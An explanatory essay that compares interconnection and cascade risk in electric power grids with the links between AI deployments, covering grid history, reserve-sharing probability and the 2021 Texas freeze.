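# Power Grid Interconnection and Cascade Risk in Interlinked AI Deployments

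## Power stations, AI deployments and the ways each can be linked

In electric power, an interconnection is a link through which separately run systems can supply or affect each other, usually a transmission line between two companies' networks. According to Penn State's *Creation and Evolution of Electricity Distribution*, neighbouring electric companies in the United States built such links to make supply more reliable and to share surplus generation. Disturbances can also spread through these links. In August 2003, one that began in Ohio blacked out an area with an estimated 50 million people. AI deployments, meaning AI models put to use in particular products, organisations or workflows, now also depend on one another. Does linking them make them more reliable but expose them to rare large failures, as linking power stations did?

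How a link affects cascade risk depends on what passes along it. Power stations exchange only electric power, while AI deployments can share buildings, take over each other's requests, read each other's text and run similar models. There is little reason to expect all of these links to behave like power lines.

### How a power system keeps running

A central station is a power plant that supplies many customers over wires, unlike a generator on a customer's own premises. The customers' demand for power is called the load. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 blackout, describes how power travels from the station to its customers. Generators produce power at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. Transformers raise the voltage to 230,000 or more for long-distance transmission, because high-voltage transmission loses less energy as heat in the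 wires. Other transformers then lower it to the 120 volts used in most American homes. The long-distance lines meet at substations and form a grid.

North America has three large grids, joined only by a few direct-current ties. Each is a synchronous grid, an alternating-current network whose generators all turn in step at one frequency. The 2003 blackout stayed inside the eastern grid.

Electricity moves at close to the speed of light and grids store little of it, so generation has to match load from moment to moment. Batteries now cover part of the gap, but their output has to be matched to load too. A mismatch changes the grid's frequency, which in North America should stay at 60 hertz (cycles per second). When someone switches on a kettle, every generator on the grid takes on a little more work and slows very slightly. The educational site Practical Engineering compares the generators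 to locomotives hauling one train up a hill, where extra weight slows all of them until the throttles open. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Keeping the Lights On* (2018) explains that the correction comes from a mix of physics, automatic controls and human operators, over times that range from hundredths of a second to minutes. If the frequency drops too far, vibration can damage turbine blades. Automatic equipment then begins load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off blocks of customers to keep the rest of the system running.

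Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current. Frequency is the same across a synchronous grid, but voltage varies from place to place and operators have to support it locally. They use reactive power, the part of an alternating supply that sustains the magnetic and electric fields in motors, transformers and lines. Reactive power travels only short distances when lines are heavily loaded, so a city can run short of voltage support even when the surrounding grid has spare generation.

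Power divides among all the available paths in a grid, and more of it flows through lines with lower impedance (opposition to alternating current), so operators limit the flow on a line mainly by changing how much particular generators produce. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and if it sags close enough to a tree, current can jump the gap. To prevent such damage, automatic devices called relays disconnect equipment when their measurements pass a set limit. Disconnecting a line protects it, but the power it carried immediately shifts to other lines.

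North American operators therefore follow the N-1 criterion, running the grid so that it could lose its most important generator or line and still stay within its emergency limits. After such a loss, the rules described by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force gave operators at most 30 minutes to prepare the grid for the next one.

### The layers of an AI deployment

An insurer's staff might use an AI assistant to summarise claims. An employee types into an application, which is the product that includes the screens, stored documents and standing instructions. The application sends the text to a provider, a company that runs AI models and sells access to them, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). The provider's servers run the model, the trained system that produces the answer. Those servers may belong to a cloud company, which rents out computing,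 and they sit in a data centre, a building that houses servers and has its own power supply and cooling. In an AI deployment, load means the stream of requests and the computation they need.

Some deployments add an agent, an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal, using tools or other systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. The insurer's agent might read the claim, look up the policy, notice that a receipt is missing and write to the customer for it.

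Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, use a finer division, with eleven layers from hardware and power up to agents. They expect failures to spread upward more often than downward, since each layer depends on the ones beneath it. A bug in system software, for example, can make everything above it unusable. Failures can also spread downward when an agent's poor choices aggravate a weakness in a lower layer. Xing and Lin reason from the structure of the layers and don't give failure counts, but their argument about upward spread is hard to dispute.

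A single company can operate on several layers. A cloud company, for example, may also train models and sell applications. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 actors. The resulting network contains loops. One entry has ByteDance reaching OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud. Cen and colleagues checked 50 entries by hand and fully confirmed 45, while four of the other five had sources they could no longer check. The map leaves out private contracts. It also records who deals with whom but not whether a customer would stop working if its supplier failed, which is what matters for the comparison with power grids.

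### Four links between deployments

**Shared facilities.** A hospital's note-taking assistant and a bank's chatbot come from different companies and never interact, but both run in the same data centre. If the cooling fails, both stop. Sharing a data centre is probably common, because a few companies own much of the computing. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes nearly all AI deployments as dependent on firms such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud for computing, storage and networking. Two customers of the same cloud company may still use data centres on different continents, so sharing a supplier is weaker evidence that they would fail together than sharing a building.

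**Traffic can move from a failed service to a working one.** A travel company's chatbot normally sends questions to one provider, but its software sends them to another when the first returns errors. This switch to a backup is called failover, and many companies leave it to a gateway, a program that sits between applications and several providers. Of the four links, failover is the most like a power line between two companies, because spare capacity in one place covers a loss in another and the backup provider suddenly takes on extra load.

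The substitute is not always equivalent. *ContinuityBench* (2026) points out that existing gateways treat each request as a separate transaction, so the backup model receives the customer's latest message without the conversation before it. If a traveller describes a trip and later writes "book the second one", the backup model will reply without having seen the list of options.

**Outputs used as inputs.** An airline's assistant summarises a passenger's complaint, and a payment agent at another company reads the summary and issues a refund. If the summary has the wrong flight, the refund is wrong too. An error cascade occurs when a wrong statement or decision spreads in this way through AI systems that take each other's outputs as inputs. Reid and colleagues count any route by which one agent affects another as a channel, including direct messages and files that both can edit.

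In mid-2026, AI agents were linked less than talk of agent networks might suggest. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents across business functions by design. Coding tools did start several worker agents at once, and agents working for different employees could interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Customer-facing systems mostly passed a query from one component to the next with the whole original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The consultation covered only a selection of firms in a market that changes quickly, so its findings may not apply to other firms or stay current.

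**Similar models.** Suppose two employers that have no contact with each other use the same model to screen job applications. If it misreads an unusual but good CV, both reject the applicant. The use of the same or very similar models by many separate decision-makers is usually called monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider the extreme case, where one algorithm makes every decision of a given type, and conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models' answers agree more closely with each other than with the truth, and that the effect is worse among larger models and among models from the same company.

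### Cascading failure and common-cause failure

Suppose two identical lines feed a town whose load is 120 megawatts. Each line can safely carry 100 and each carries 60. One sags into a tree and its relay disconnects it. All 120 megawatts now flow through the other, which overheats until its relay disconnects it as well, and the town goes dark. That is a cascading failure, a sequence in which one component's failure causes the next to fail. (The town's operators had also broken the N-1 criterion, since the loss of either line was enough to overload the other.)

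Suppose two power stations stand on the same river, each serving its own town, with no power line between them. The river floods and disables both. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail from one shared cause without any of them making another fail.

The cases differ in whether the second component would have failed even if the first had kept working. The second station would have flooded anyway, while the second line would have survived. The remedies also differ. In the town with two lines, operators could have saved most of the supply by quickly shedding 20 megawatts of load. Shedding load would not have prevented the flooding, but a station on higher ground would have stayed dry.

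Common causes are also easy to miss in the records of a single component. If two stations are each out of action 1 per cent of the time, for independent reasons, both are out together 0.01 per cent of the time. A flood that disables both for a further 0.1 per cent of the time raises each station's downtime only to about 1.1 per cent, but it raises the time both are out about elevenfold, to about 0.11 per cent.

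Engineers' definitions mostly respect this distinction. *Initial review of methods for cascading failure analysis* (Baldick, Chowdhury, Dobson and colleagues, 2008) defines a cascade in a power system as a sequence of dependent failures that weakens the system step by step. It counts software, procedures and people as parts of the system, so one failure may lead to the next through an overload, a relay that acted wrongly or an operator who did nothing. That breadth makes the concept usable for AI. The international standard reproduced in *Common-Cause Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, requires that common-cause failures not be consequences of each other. Usage in nuclear safety is looser. Guidance on the website of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, includes "consequential failures" under common-mode failure, a closely related term. A comparison between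 grids and AI needs the stricter definition, because the looser one would put the town's two lines and the flooded stations under the same term.

Many real events combine a common cause with a cascade. Lightning can strike a tower that carries two lines and disable both, which is a common-cause failure. The power they carried can then overload a third line and start a cascade.

Similar models are a common cause of failure, not a physical connection. When the two employers reject the same applicant, the CV has exposed a weakness that was in both systems from the day they were installed, and cutting every cable between their offices would change nothing. Neither employer gains spare capacity from the other, as it could through a power line. A common model may have other benefits, such as consistency, which Hedden and Raghavan mention.

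Failures can spread from one AI deployment to another through failover or through outputs used as inputs, so both kinds of link can carry a cascade. Shared facilities are harder to classify. If a data centre floods and two providers inside it stop, each provider's failure is a consequence of the data centre's, which looks like a short cascade up the layers. Between the two providers, though, the flood is a common cause, because neither brought the other down. The common-cause description matters more to a customer who pays one provider as a backup for the other, because failover between them gives no protection against the flood.

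Simultaneous failure is therefore poor evidence of a cascade. Two AI services that go down in the same hour may have overloaded each other, or they may both have relied on a hosting provider that failed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue similarly that in much larger disasters the initial failure and its spread need separate explanations, and that evidence for one does not establish the other.

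### Loss of service and wrong output

Power systems mostly fail by stopping. They can also supply poor-quality power, such as low voltage that damages motors, but instruments measure this directly. An AI service can also stop, in which case requests time out or return error codes, or it can keep responding but give wrong answers.

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, call these loud and silent failures. They found a silent one while testing a gateway with hundreds of simultaneous conversations. Two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, called the model and saved an updated version, and the later save erased what the other had added. Parts of conversations were lost, yet every request returned a success code. Pandey and Singh noticed only because a separate measure of how consistently the model kept to its role had dropped. They conclude that the most severe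 failures in gateways are silent. Their catalogue has five entries, two of them silent, so it shows that such failures exist but gives little evidence of how often they happen.

Commercial services have had the same trouble. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a September incident notice on the company's status page, dealt with degraded answers rather than downtime. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another run of complaints, which the company traced in April 2026, after a month of looking into users' reports, to three separate changes in Claude Code, its programming tool, and two related products. The faults lay in the application layer and the API was unaffected, so a business that called the same models from its own software would have escaped them.

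Protective equipment detects outages much more easily than wrong output. A relay compares a current or voltage with a limit. Ordinary failover similarly responds to errors and timeouts, so a fluent summary with the wrong flight number does not trigger it, and a payment agent relying on that summary issues the refund. Computer code is a partial exception because a program can run it and test the result. A person usually has to read a claim summary or hiring decision to find a mistake.

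## Why electric companies connected their stations

In the first decades of public supply, most electric companies ran isolated systems. Each needed enough plant for its own busiest hour, plus some spare, because it could not draw power from a neighbour when a generator broke down. Much of this plant stood idle most of the time but still cost money. *Electricity Supply in the United Kingdom* (1987), a chronology by the Electricity Council, which then coordinated the British industry, gives the cost of Brighton's electricity in 1892 as 7 pence for each kilowatt-hour sold. Producing the electricity accounted for 2 pence, and keeping the plant ready accounted for the other 5.

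Linking stations could reduce both costs, but the cost of readiness offered more to save.

### Load factor and diversity

Load factor is average load divided by peak load. A company with a load factor of 25 per cent needs four times as much plant as it would if its customers drew the same energy at a constant rate, so its plant cost per unit sold is four times as high.

A company can raise its load factor by supplying customers whose demand peaks at different times. Engineers call this difference in timing diversity. In *Managing Change*, the historian Hughes gives examples from the early twentieth century. Electrochemical works drew power steadily day and night, lighting peaked in the evening, and industry and transport peaked at other hours. In a large enough region, the later sunset in the west also helped by delaying the lighting peak there.

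Suppose a mill town and a seaside town have the following loads, in megawatts, over three eight-hour periods.

| | Night | Day | Evening | Average | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill town | 10 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| Seaside town | 5 | 20 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Both together | 15 | 80 | 70 | 55 | 69% |

Supplied separately, the towns need 60 and 50 megawatts of plant, 110 in total before any reserve. Their combined demand never exceeds 80 megawatts. The diversity factor is the sum of the separate peaks divided by the joint peak, here 110 divided by 80, or about 1.4.

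If each town keeps 40 megawatts of generating plant, the line between them has to carry only 20 megawatts. By day the seaside town sends 20 megawatts to the mills, and in the evening the mill town sends 10 back. The line replaces 30 megawatts of plant, so the towns save money if it costs less than that plant would.

The towns also become dependent on the line. Each town could once supply itself, but if the line now fails at midday, the mill town has to cut off a third of its load. The towns could avoid this by keeping all their old plant, but then they would lose the saving on plant.

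The saving also depends on peaks occurring at different times, and engineers sometimes overestimated how far apart they were. In 1932 J. N. Waite, the city electrical engineer of Hull, reported that on an estate of 500 working-class houses, the electrical equipment in each house could draw 8.6 kilowatts but added only 0.2 kilowatts to the peak load on the generators. He concluded that this justified cheap electricity for small houses. But every house also had a coal fire and boiler, so the residents may have had little use for their electric cookers in winter, when demand was highest. According to the Electricity Council, later research indicated that households' peak demand rose in proportion to their consumption.

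### Water, steam and the order of running

Stations differ as much as customers do. A water-powered station has no fuel bill, but its output depends on the river, while a steam station burns coal but can run in a drought. At the International Electrical Congress in St. Louis in 1904, R. F. Hayward, an engineer with the Utah Light & Power Company, explained how to combine the two. *Making Connections* (LaRiccia, Gramlich and Kaplan, 2026) recounts that Hayward's company had joined its system to the neighbouring Telluride Power Company's. The shared network had six water plants, two steam plants and 420 miles of high-voltage line.

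Hayward's method was to run water stations without reservoirs at full load all the time, since any water they didn't use would be lost. When water was scarce, the steam plants also ran at full load around the clock, and the station with a reservoir covered the peaks, so its limited water was saved for the few hours that needed it most. When water was plentiful, the steam plants handled only peaks and emergencies, or shut down. Hayward thought this was cheaper than using steam or water alone. The same reasoning applied over a year, because different streams run low in different seasons.

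LaRiccia and colleagues date these developments from 1896, but the link between two independent companies probably came later. Cravath's *Power Transmission in Utah*, which drew on Hayward's experience up to the end of 1900, described three water stations but did not mention Telluride. Three separate companies opened those stations in 1896 and 1897, and the stations came under one system only after the companies merged.

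Cravath's article also has early signs of both the benefit and the danger of connecting stations. Snowslides partly dammed the stream in Big Cottonwood Canyon two or three times a year, for about 20 hours, and having several stations made an interruption less likely. However, two of the three stations took their water from the same stream, one just below the other, so a single slide could leave both short of water. The danger involved fuses, which are wires that melt and cut off a circuit when the current is too high. On a network with everything connected, one blown fuse usually meant that many more would blow, and Hayward had left fuses out of the high-voltage circuits.

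Linking coal-fired stations was useful even where there was no water power. Operators could give the steady part of the load, called base load, to the most efficient station and start the others only for the peaks. At night the mill town and the seaside town together need 15 megawatts, so the more efficient station can supply both while the other shuts down.

### Chicago and Tyneside

Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's Commonwealth Edison, sought diversity of demand mainly by expanding one company. He bought up rivals, replaced small stations with a few large ones, and offered low prices to streetcar lines and other customers that would use power when lamps were off. The Electricity Council records that in 1912 the company's Fisk Street station received a 25-megawatt turbine generator, the largest yet built in Britain.

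Factories were an obvious source of daytime load, but many had their own generators. *Historical Cases for Contemporary Electricity Decisions* (Cohn, 2020) reports that American manufacturers strongly preferred in-house plants at the start of the twentieth century. They moved to central stations as operating costs and technology changed, and finally under the pressure of the First World War. Insull also wanted protection from competitors. Hughes names him among the utility magnates who accepted state regulation in return for a monopoly over a large area. Common ownership made it easier to link stations because a single company received all the savings and didn't have to negotiate over them.

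In north-east England, the consulting engineer Charles Merz helped build a regional system around the Newcastle upon Tyne Electric Supply Company, which his father had co-founded. Other power companies joined, and by 1916 the system covered 1,400 square miles and served industries that produced about a fifth of Britain's coal, a third of its iron and half of its ships. These customers gave the system a very high load factor.

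The region also had some of the most efficient stations of the time. According to the Electricity Council, North Tees, which opened in 1921, burned less than 2 pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour, compared with nearly 4.5 at Carville in 1903. Higher steam pressure and better use of heat explain much of the improvement, so interconnection wasn't the only cause. But large stations are economical only if they have enough customers to keep them running, and a regional network provided those customers.

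### Two American lines between separate companies

In New York, two power systems could cover each other's shortages. In 1931 Niagara Hudson, which owned 26 water-powered stations upstate, and New York Edison, which relied on steam, proposed a 107-mile line from Greenbush, near Albany, to Dunwoodie in Yonkers. According to evidence from Niagara Hudson's engineer J. D. Whittemore, the city's demand in December exceeded its demand at any other time of year by more than 200 megawatts for two or three hours a day. This peak lasted fewer than 100 hours a year, so on its own the city needed generating plant that would stand idle about 99 per cent of the time. The line could bring water power south for the December peak and send steam power north when the rivers were low.

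The companies estimated that connecting would save New York Edison $10 million in plant and Niagara Hudson $4 million. They wanted their application approved, but the state's Public Service Commission thought their forecasts were conservative.

The earlier Roseland–Bushkill line, announced in 1927, joined three companies across the border between New Jersey and Pennsylvania. It ran 44 miles and created a power pool of more than 2 gigawatts, then the largest in the United States. New Jersey's regulator estimated the avoided spending on plant at $20 million. It also valued the protection against problems affecting only some stations, such as a strike or bad weather that delayed fuel deliveries.

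### The British grid

Of these cases, Britain had the most fragmented supply and made the most deliberate attempt to connect it. In 1916, 230 private companies and 327 local authorities sold electricity there. A 1919 law set up commissioners to organise regional schemes but gave them no power to compel anyone. The Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926 created the Central Electricity Board, which chose the stations to keep in regular use, built a 132,000-volt network between them, bought their output and sold it to local suppliers. Workers put up the last of the original towers in September 1933.

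The savings were large. According to the Electricity Council's chronology, the proportion of spare generating plant had fallen from 80 per cent to about 15 per cent by 1938. The chronology doesn't define the percentage, but it most likely means plant in excess of peak load, as a percentage of that peak. On this reading, a system with a peak of 100 megawatts went from 180 megawatts of plant to about 115. If the percentage were a share of all plant, 80 per cent spare would mean 500 megawatts of plant for the same peak, which is hard to believe of a whole country.

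Later official practice supports measuring spare capacity against peak demand. In a written answer in Hansard (1979), the record of Parliament, a minister gave the margin as 26.5 per cent, based on 55.8 gigawatts of plant and a peak of 44.1 gigawatts. As a share of all plant, the margin would have been 21 per cent.

The usable margin was smaller than 15 per cent because some of the plant was always under repair. According to another ministerial answer, in Hansard (1947), 5.7 per cent of capacity was out of action for maintenance and repair in 1938. If that much was out at peak load, the system with 115 megawatts had about 108 available, or 8 per cent more than it needed. Operators prefer to do repairs in summer, so the winter margin was probably somewhat larger. Britain could manage with such a small margin partly because separate stations seldom break down together, so many of them can share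 one reserve.

The Electricity Council valued the saving in capital at 75 per cent of the cost of building the grid. British Official Wireless' *Highest in History*, a news report of March 1937, gives the Board's own earlier estimate of £14 million saved against about £30 million spent, or just under half. Both figures presumably rest on the assumption that separate suppliers would otherwise have continued to keep large reserves. Even on the higher estimate, the saving in reserve plant had not yet paid for the grid, and the rest of the case for building it depended on cheaper generation.

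Generation costs fell by 24 per cent. Merz's firm had forecast a drop of 42 per cent between 1925 and 1932, though the two periods may not match closely enough for a fair comparison. Some of the fall would have happened without a grid, because efficient new stations were replacing old ones.

Most of the reduction in spare plant also came before Britain had a fully national system. The Monopolies and Mergers Commission explains in *The electricity supply industry and the Central Electricity Generating Board* (1987) that the Board had designed a set of regional grids, linked so that they could supply one another in emergencies. The grids began to operate as one system only in 1938. Regional links seem to have been enough to achieve much of the reduction.

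They also made a regional blackout possible. On Sunday 29 July 1934, with some lines out for maintenance, one generating set at Battersea in London and two at Deptford tripped. Thirteen other stations made up 90 megawatts for 15 minutes. Then a third Deptford set switched off, lines at Barking overloaded, and one disconnection led to another until a large part of south-east England lost power, in places for two hours. The Electricity Council notes that the plant arrangements for that Sunday had not allowed for the loss of two major stations.

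By 1938, London depended on far fewer power stations than before. In November of that year, a member of Parliament asked what would happen if air raids damaged them. Hansard (1938) records the government's answer that the grid could bring in power from other parts of the country. This would work only if the lines survived and those other parts had power to spare.

### Why the links came late

Engineers understood most of these gains by 1904, yet large interconnected systems took decades longer. Kiesling and Clay explain the delay in the United States in *Innovation, Interconnection, and Institutions*. A large integrated system offered no benefit in the 1880s but began to offer one around the First World War. By then, separate companies found it hard to coordinate, and the new state utility commissions made agreements even harder. A line between two states could involve two commissions, each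 responsible for its own state's customers.

Kiesling and Clay's best evidence comes from wartime. When demand outran supply in places such as Buffalo and Pittsburgh during the First World War, military engineers worked with the companies to connect networks and plan new plant. Before the Second World War, rising demand and a southern drought led to a power pool across seventeen states. Companies connected their networks when the government made it easier for them to agree to do so. But war also made power shortages more urgent, so we can't tell from these episodes how much regulation had contributed to the earlier delay. Similarly, British Official Wireless' *Electric Power Supply*, a news report on the Central Electricity Board's work early in the Second World War, quotes the Board as attributing Britain's grid largely to weaknesses in supply that the previous war had exposed.

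The commissions in New York and New Jersey fit the argument less well, since both supported the lines they considered. But LaRiccia and colleagues chose lines that companies built, so their cases can't show how many others a commission blocked or discouraged.

Connecting systems often led to disputes over control. Critics of the Roseland–Bushkill line feared that linked companies would act as one great trust. New Jersey's regulator replied that connecting systems was more like railways exchanging cars than like a merger. The three companies kept authority over their own systems, and each appointed one member to a committee that handled exchanges of power. In New York, Frank Walsh of the State Power Authority had the decision on the Greenbush–Dunwoodie line postponed because he feared the line would obstruct public water-power projects. Walsh and the commission settled the matter by adding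 language to protect the Authority's access to the St. Lawrence River. Cohn describes how some town-owned utilities resisted links altogether because they thought links would lead to domination by private companies.

The savings also caused arguments. Milo Maltbie, who chaired New York's commission, had said he would favour such links if the companies passed the savings on to consumers at once. It is also hard to divide the savings between the companies. In the example of the two towns, the mill town avoids 20 megawatts of plant and the seaside town only 10, yet the seaside town sends twice as much power. The seaside town could reasonably ask for a payment, but the load figures don't determine how much.

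In Britain, local authorities protected their own supply businesses, and some had also invested in gas lighting. Merz failed to win parliamentary approval for a unified London system in 1905. According to a 1918 report, 70 authorities supplied London from about 70 stations, at 10 frequencies and 24 voltages. Transformers could connect systems with different voltages, but not systems with different frequencies.

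The national frequency standard was hardest on Merz's own region, because the Board chose 50 cycles per second and the Tyneside system ran at 40. Parliament had budgeted £10.5 million for conversion across the country. By 1930, Hughes reports, the estimate for the north-east alone was £9 million, and the Board had found that machines to convert between the two frequencies were impractical. Local suppliers and factories objected to the disruption. They could also argue that their load factor was already so high that joining a larger system would save them little. The conversion went ahead after the government contributed several million pounds in unemployment grants.

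## How sharing reserves lowers the risk of shortage

Linked companies benefited from diversity of demand, and they could also build less generating capacity by sharing one reserve, meaning capacity beyond expected peak load, because their generators seldom broke down at the same time. Some early companies without links used lead-acid batteries beside the power plant to meet peak demand, which LaRiccia and colleagues describe as exceedingly expensive. Elementary probability is enough to calculate how much a shared reserve saves and the conditions under which the saving disappears.

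### The chance of running short

A forced outage is the unplanned loss of a generating unit. A unit's forced outage rate is the time it spends broken down divided by the total time it spends either broken down or running. *Probabilistic Fundamentals Workshop Course Materials* (2017), from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, lists Canadian rates of about 2 per cent for water-powered units and 7 per cent for fossil-fuel units. The rate also varies a good deal with age, and coal units 36 to 40 years old had a rate of 13 per cent.

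Loss-of-load probability is the chance that available capacity falls short of load in a given period. Take a system of n identical units, each out of action with probability q, and assume that they fail independently, so that one unit's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. The probability that exactly k units are out is given by the binomial formula:

P(k) = C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. If the system can lose r units and still meet its load, the loss-of-load probability is the sum of P(k) over all k greater than r. When units differ in size, engineers instead build a table of every possible loss of capacity and its probability, adding one unit at a time.

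Suppose a utility has five units of 100 megawatts, each out 5 per cent of the time, and a peak load of 400 megawatts. It can meet that load with one unit out. The chance that none is out is 0.95⁵, or 77.38 per cent, and the chance that exactly one is out is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 20.36 per cent. The remaining 2.26 per cent is the chance of a shortage at peak load.

If this utility is joined to an identical one, the pair has ten units and a peak of 800 megawatts. It can lose any two units and still meet that peak, and the chance of a shortage falls to 1.15 per cent. The improvement comes from the times when one utility has lost two units and the other has lost none and can spare one. It doesn't come from extra plant or diversity of demand, because the ratio of plant to load hasn't changed and the two peaks coincide.

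| Arrangement | Units | Peak load (MW) | Reserve (% of peak) | Chance of shortage at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One utility | 5 | 400 | 25 | 2.26% |
| Two joined | 10 | 800 | 25 | 1.15% |
| Ten joined | 50 | 4,000 | 25 | 0.003% |
| Ten joined, with less plant | 46 | 4,000 | 15 | 0.75% |

Ten joined utilities could keep all 50 units for greater reliability, or give up some of that gain to save money by keeping fewer. With 46 units, their reserve would be 15 per cent instead of 25, and their risk of shortage would still be below the original 2.26 per cent. With 45 units, the risk would be 2.39 per cent, slightly above the original.

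Larger systems need proportionally less reserve because random outages partly average out. The expected number of broken units grows in proportion to the number of units in the fleet, but the standard deviation, or typical deviation, grows only with the square root of the number of units. The standard deviation is about half a unit, or 12 per cent of peak load, for the single utility, and about one and a half units, or 4 per cent of combined peak load, for the ten together.

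### One day in ten years

Engineers were discussing probability methods for this problem in the 1930s. Calabrese, who worked for Consolidated Edison in New York, gave an early full treatment in *Generating Reserve Capacity Determined by the Probability Method* (1947) and examined the effect of interconnections in a second paper in 1951. *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues, 2021) reports that Calabrese and many who followed him calculated the loss-of-load expectation, which is the average number of days on which the day's highest load would exceed the available capacity. During the 1960s the North American industry settled on one such day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year, as an acceptable risk, and this remains the most common planning standard there.

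Planners often convert the standard to 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year, which is a much weaker requirement. A system could have one-hour shortages on 24 different days and still meet it. Stephen and colleagues also call the original figure arbitrary. Earlier writers wanted each operator to weigh the cost of shortages against the cost of preventing them, but later planners mostly took one day in ten years as given.

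The standard is far stricter than anything in the table's first two rows. If the 400-megawatt peak came every day, the single utility would run short on about eight days a year. To get below 0.1 days, it would need seven units, a reserve of 75 per cent. Ten joined utilities would need 49 units between them, a reserve of 22.5 per cent. Joining therefore reduces the required reserve more when the standard is stricter, and the drop here is similar in size to Britain's fall in spare plant, from 80 per cent to about 15. Real load is below its peak on most days, which makes the standard easier to meet. EPRI's *Regional Standards*, from an American electricity research institute, reports that the standard usually results in a planning margin of more than 10 per cent.

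These results also depend on the load forecast. In an example from NERC's course materials, a system of five 20-megawatt units with a peak load of 60 megawatts has an expected 1.5 hours of shortage a year. If the peak has a one-in-five chance of being 65 megawatts and a one-in-five chance of being 55, the expected shortage rises to 3.7 hours, because the higher peak adds much more risk than the lower one removes. Connecting more utilities won't average out a forecasting error that they all share.

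### What the link has to provide

The worked example assumes that failures are independent, that the lines can carry whatever power one utility needs from another, that one utility's output is as good as another's, and that the neighbours are willing to help.

NERC's materials include an example of two systems joined by a line that is sometimes too small. System A has three 20-megawatt units, each out 10 per cent of the time, and System B has two 30-megawatt units, each out 20 per cent of the time. Each system has a load of 30 megawatts. Alone, A runs short whenever two or more of its units are out, which is 2.8 per cent of the time. A 20-megawatt line to B cuts this to 1.07 per cent. Some risk remains because B can help only when both its units are running, and because the line can't carry the 30 megawatts that A needs when all three of its units fail.

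For B, the same line makes shortages smaller but no less frequent. B runs short only when both its units are out, which happens 4 per cent of the time. It then needs 30 megawatts, but the line can carry only 20.

Line capacity can matter more than generating capacity. In another of NERC's examples, a hydroelectric plant serves a distant load over two lines, and the load peaks at 70 megawatts. If each line can carry 75 megawatts, the load runs short on 0.75 days a year. With the same generators but lines that can carry only 50 megawatts each, one line can't serve the peak alone, and the load runs short on 3.57 days a year.

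Interchangeable output is the easiest condition for electricity to meet. Once two systems run at the same frequency, a customer's motor works equally well on power from either company.

A utility's willingness to share depends partly on what the neighbours have promised each other. If each of the two joined utilities in the worked example gives away only what it doesn't need, each runs short about 0.6 per cent of the time, and the 1.15 per cent is the chance that at least one of them does. If they agree to share every shortage equally, both run short for the full 1.15 per cent, though each cuts off fewer customers. Either arrangement is better than 2.26 per cent. But under equal sharing, a utility whose own units are all running may have to disconnect customers because its neighbour has lost three.

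### A fault that all the units share

Suppose the ten utilities keep all 50 units, but a shared fault disables every unit 1 per cent of the time. The chance of a shortage is then 0.99 × 0.003 per cent from periods without the fault plus 1 per cent from the fault itself, or about 1 per cent in total. That is more than 300 times the original 0.003 per cent, and adding units exposed to the same fault cannot bring it below 1 per cent.

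Joining still helps a little, since a utility on its own would run short 3.2 per cent of the time. It helps more if the fault is local. If each utility has its own such fault 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the ten together run short about 0.6 per cent of the time, and more reserve would lower that further. A link protects against a common cause of failure only if it connects to utilities which that cause doesn't affect.

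The shared fault can be in a single component. NERC's hydroelectric plant has four units and falls short on 0.61 days a year if only the units' own failures are counted. If all four feed through one transformer that is out 0.2 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 1.34 days. If each unit has its own equally unreliable transformer, the figure is 0.73 days.

A common cause can make a shortage likely without disabling every unit. Suppose severe cold occurs 1 per cent of the time and raises each unit's outage rate from 5 to 40 per cent. The average rate over the year is only 5.35 per cent. At that rate, the binomial formula for 50 units gives a shortage probability of about 0.005 per cent. The true probability is again about 1 per cent, because a shortage is almost certain during severe cold.

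Hanser (2026), in *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage*, recommends calculating the probability separately for each state of the weather, using the outage rates and loads for that state, and then averaging the results. This works if failures are independent once the weather is known. But the states that matter most are rare, so planners have few records from which to estimate their outage rates.

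Hanser also claims that, on the available record, no interruption has come from independent outages happening to coincide. The large failures had common causes or were cascades. This is a good reason to distrust a very small calculated probability of shortage, but the calculation is still worth doing. Planners hold reserves to keep independent outages from causing blackouts, and the absence of such blackouts is partly due to those reserves.

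### The Texas freeze of February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. Before the winter of 2020–21, it tested an extreme case in which load peaked at 67,208 megawatts and outages reached 13,953. It expected to have 82,513 megawatts of capacity, so even then it would have 1,352 to spare. The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), found that an average of 34,000 megawatts was unavailable for more than two days, from 15 to 17 February. It estimated that load would have reached 76,819 megawatts if operators hadn't reduced it. At the worst point, they were cutting 20,000 megawatts of load. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, most of them from causes connected to the outages.

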